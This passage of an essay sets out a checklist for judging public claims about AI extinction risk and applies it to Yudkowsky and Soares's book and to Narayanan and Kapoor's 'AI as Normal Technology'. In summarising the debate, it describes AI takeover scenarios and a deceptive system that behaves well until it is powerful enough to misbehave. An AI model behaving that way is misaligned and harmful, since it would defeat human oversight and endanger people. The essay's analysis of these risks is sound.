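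Other research suggests process accountability has limits. De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that it improved judgment in fairly simple tasks but not in more complex ones. According to *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), holding people accountable generally didn't help with highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made judgments worse. Judging AI risk is complex and increasingly political, so we shouldn't expect too much from asking people to explain their reasoning.

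### Open-mindedness and accuracy

Some habits of thought are associated with accuracy. One is actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to look for evidence against one's own view and to revise the view when the evidence calls for it. Psychologists measure it by asking whether people agree with statements such as "Beliefs should always be revised in response to new information or evidence", an item in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*.

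*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Tetlock, 2015) reports on 743 people who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. Open-mindedness, cognitive ability and political knowledge were among the traits that predicted accuracy. *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* (Haran, Ritov and Mellers, 2013) compares open-minded thinking with other traits that might make people persist in looking for information, such as grit. Only open-minded thinking predicted performance, and it did so because open-minded people collected more information.

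Haran and colleagues add that this helps to the extent that the available information predicts what will happen. That information may predict extinction poorly, in which case reading AI research diligently would help less than doing the same with election polls. Still, *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* reports that such traits help identify good forecasters when there is little past performance to judge by, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinction.

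A critic can't make a public figure fill in a questionnaire, but can look for the same habits in what the person has written.

### Six things to check

The United States issued standards for its intelligence analysts in 2007. Analysts have to describe how reliable their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives, and explain any change in their analysis. The checklist below adapts those ideas to opinions about AI risk, whether they rate the risk high or low.

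1. Does the person define the event, with its deadline and conditions? If not, they can explain away any result. Tetlock and Mellers expect that people under pressure to be accurate will try to reclassify their errors as "almost right" or "just off on timing".
2. Does the person state their reasons? Readers can then find the step they reject. The reasons should also show that the number is a probability. Someone who says 10% because underestimating the danger would be worse than overestimating it has mixed the stakes into the estimate.
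3. Does the person answer the strongest opposing case? Anticipating what reasonable critics would say is the main benefit that Tetlock sees in good accountability. The best test is whether those critics would recognise their own argument.
4. Does the person say in advance what evidence would change their view? After an event, it is easy to decide that it fits what we already believed.
5. Does the person record revisions? Good Judgment (2022), a forecasting company, compared people's first forecasts with updated ones made on the same days and found the updates 23% more accurate. People who bother to update may also be better forecasters to begin with. A dated record lets readers see both the change and the reason for it.
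6. Does the person disclose their interests? Readers then know where to look harder.

If someone can answer these questions about their estimate, it is also less open to the complaint in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that p(doom) serves to "launder vague intuitions and fears", because everyone can see the intuitions behind it.

### Checking *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

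In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods anything like today's, it will kill everyone on Earth. They argue that because companies grow AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, the systems end up with goals that nobody chose. They compare this with human appetite. Evolution shaped people to seek food rich in energy, and people then invented sweeteners that have none. A superintelligence with goals nobody chose, they argue, would want resources that people need to live and would win any fight over them.

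The prediction is very clear about the outcome but sets no deadline, because the authors think the timing is much harder to predict than the result. That is candid, but it means that a year without catastrophe can't count against them. The prediction also depends on a vague condition, that the superintelligence is built with methods like today's. If one left us alive, someone could always say that its makers' methods weren't similar enough.

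The book's main strength is the reasons it gives. Gowers put off reading it because he feared what he might feel obliged to do afterwards. He then finished it within 24 hours, found it better than the reviews had led him to expect, and used it to organise his own thoughts, though he is still undecided about the risk. Even if each step in the argument is plausible, the steps together may not justify the title. If the conclusion needed four steps and each was 95% likely given the ones before, it would be about 81% likely. Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident than that, so they need either stronger steps or several independent routes to the same conclusion.

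Reviewers have criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's book most for its treatment of opposing views. Clara Collier objected in the magazine *Asterisk* that their argument depends on AI leaping far ahead of people quite suddenly, an assumption they hardly defend. The philosopher William MacAskill, who takes AI risk seriously, thought they had not engaged properly with earlier criticism of their ideas or with recent research on AI systems. On the leap, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even if AI improves gradually, there will be a first system that could overpower us, and no test on a weaker system can show for certain what that first system will do. But we can learn more from testing the weaker system when the step between the two is smaller, so it matters a good deal whether the leap is sudden.

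The article in Prospect starts from a more basic disagreement. It describes artificial general intelligence as an arbitrary collection of abilities that companies can measure and sell, and points out that recent scientific successes such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the structure of proteins, came from systems that do one thing very well. The book partly answers this by defining intelligence as skill at predicting and steering the world, which a machine could have without resembling a person. But it would still have to be a single skill that companies can keep improving, which many sceptics doubt.

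The book is weakest on evidence that would change its authors' minds. They spend much more effort explaining why good behaviour by today's systems shouldn't reassure us than saying what should. They could name, for example, a reliable way to read an AI system's goals and correct them before it becomes powerful. If they count misbehaving chatbots as evidence of danger, they also have to count well-behaved ones as at least slight evidence of safety.

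Yudkowsky has a better record of revising his views than his critics might expect. His 2008 chapter on biases rejected both his early lack of worry about AI and his early forecast of when it would arrive. MacAskill complains that he has revised his views too little since. Yudkowsky and his co-author also have a publicly known interest in the question, since they run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which raises money to warn people about this danger.

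### Checking *AI as Normal Technology*

In a long essay published in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change a great deal over decades while people remain in control. Inventing a method takes less time than turning it into useful products, and organisations take even longer to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around them, which took decades.

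The essay's main claim is hard to pin down, which is the opposite of the book's problem. "Normal" covers a description of AI today, a forecast and a policy recommendation, and a reader could accept one and reject the others. Later that year *Asterisk* published a joint article in which Narayanan, Kapoor and some of the people behind the *AI 2027* scenario agreed that if companies built and deployed AI as capable as people across the board in the near future, it would not be a normal technology. Their agreement helps define "normal" and lets readers know what sort of event would prove the forecast wrong.

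*The Economist* wrote sympathetically about the essay in September 2025, as an alternative to predictions of utopia and doom. Scott Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, was much less impressed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect fields where mistakes are dangerous to adopt AI slowly, and Alexander replied that doctors and lawyers had started using chatbots almost at once. Both could be right, because a doctor can ask a chatbot about a rash without putting it in charge of the patient. But the forecast then depends on what counts as adoption, which the essay's defenders should define before the next figures are published.

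Narayanan and Kapoor address the fear that AI will pursue its goals in disastrous ways. They argue that a system that misread its instructions so badly would fail at smaller tasks first, and nobody would then trust it with larger ones. This is a good reply to stories about machines that take instructions too literally. It is less convincing against the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares most, a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an ordinary engineering problem, which assumes that engineers will detect it in time.

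They also made a testable prediction that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections. So far the evidence from ForecastBench and Metaculus is mixed. The prediction would be more useful if they had said how large a lead would be "meaningful", and how much being wrong would change their minds about human control.

When Narayanan and Kapoor reissued their essay on p(doom), they left the original text unchanged and put their new comments in a separate preface, so readers can compare the two. In the preface they say that today's estimates are no more rigorous than the old ones, but not whether two years of events have changed their own view of the danger. They disclose that Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute. Their newsletter is now named after their thesis, so they would find it awkward to give the thesis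 up.

Someone who already agrees with one of these works will be tempted to grade it generously. The organisers of the forecasting tournament dealt with this by removing the forecasters' names and probabilities before other people rated their explanations. A critic couldn't hide what Yudkowsky and Soares conclude, but could give a colleague a single passage, such as a reply to an objection, and ask whether it answers the objection.

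### Careful procedure and bad judgment

People can satisfy a checklist without thinking. A company might publish a definition, some reasons and a paragraph headed "limitations", all written by someone who has no influence on what it does. Tetlock and Mellers compare such displays to Potemkin villages. Judges can best guard against this by giving most weight to the items that are hard to fake. Mentioning an opposing argument is easy, but someone who names the evidence that would change their mind may later have to admit in public that it has been found.

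Careful people can also work towards a conclusion they will never give up. For example, someone may read every opposing paper to find its weak point. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* discusses the paradox that people who score well on open-mindedness are not much better than others at avoiding bias towards their own side.

A person's record of revisions can help expose biased reasoning. She shouldn't be able to predict which way her estimate of the risk will move on average, because if she expects next year's evidence to raise it, she should raise it now. A worried person whose estimate has risen after every event, whatever it was, has probably been interpreting events to fit her view, and so has a sceptic whose estimate has never risen. But a critic also needs to look at the sizes of the revisions, because someone at 10% might reasonably lower her estimate slightly in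 most years and raise it sharply in one.

The hardest objection is that a procedure deserves trust only if it leads to accurate beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in 1979 that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On that view, a method that is usually wrong doesn't justify the beliefs it produces, however well documented it is. Some items on the checklist have evidence behind them. Open-minded people and people who updated their forecasts were more accurate, as were people in the tournament who reported using the guidelines, regardless of what the organisers were scoring. Other items, such as disclosing interests, rest mostly on common sense. All of the forecasting evidence comes from questions that were answered fairly soon, so the checklist, like the superforecasters, is untested on questions such as extinction.

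A partial solution is to hold people accountable for both their reasoning process and their accuracy. Volunteers held equally accountable for both did almost as well as those held accountable for accuracy alone, and their explanations were nearly as persuasive as those of the group held accountable for process. People who publish a view on extinction could similarly be judged on their reasoning about that question and on their accuracy on nearer ones. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares could forecast whether ten AI events will happen by 2028, and Narayanan and Kapoor could forecast the same ten, with each pair writing down its reasons before seeing the other's answers. Ten results wouldn't settle who is right about extinction, but readers would learn whether either pair's way of reasoning about AI works on questions that can be checked.
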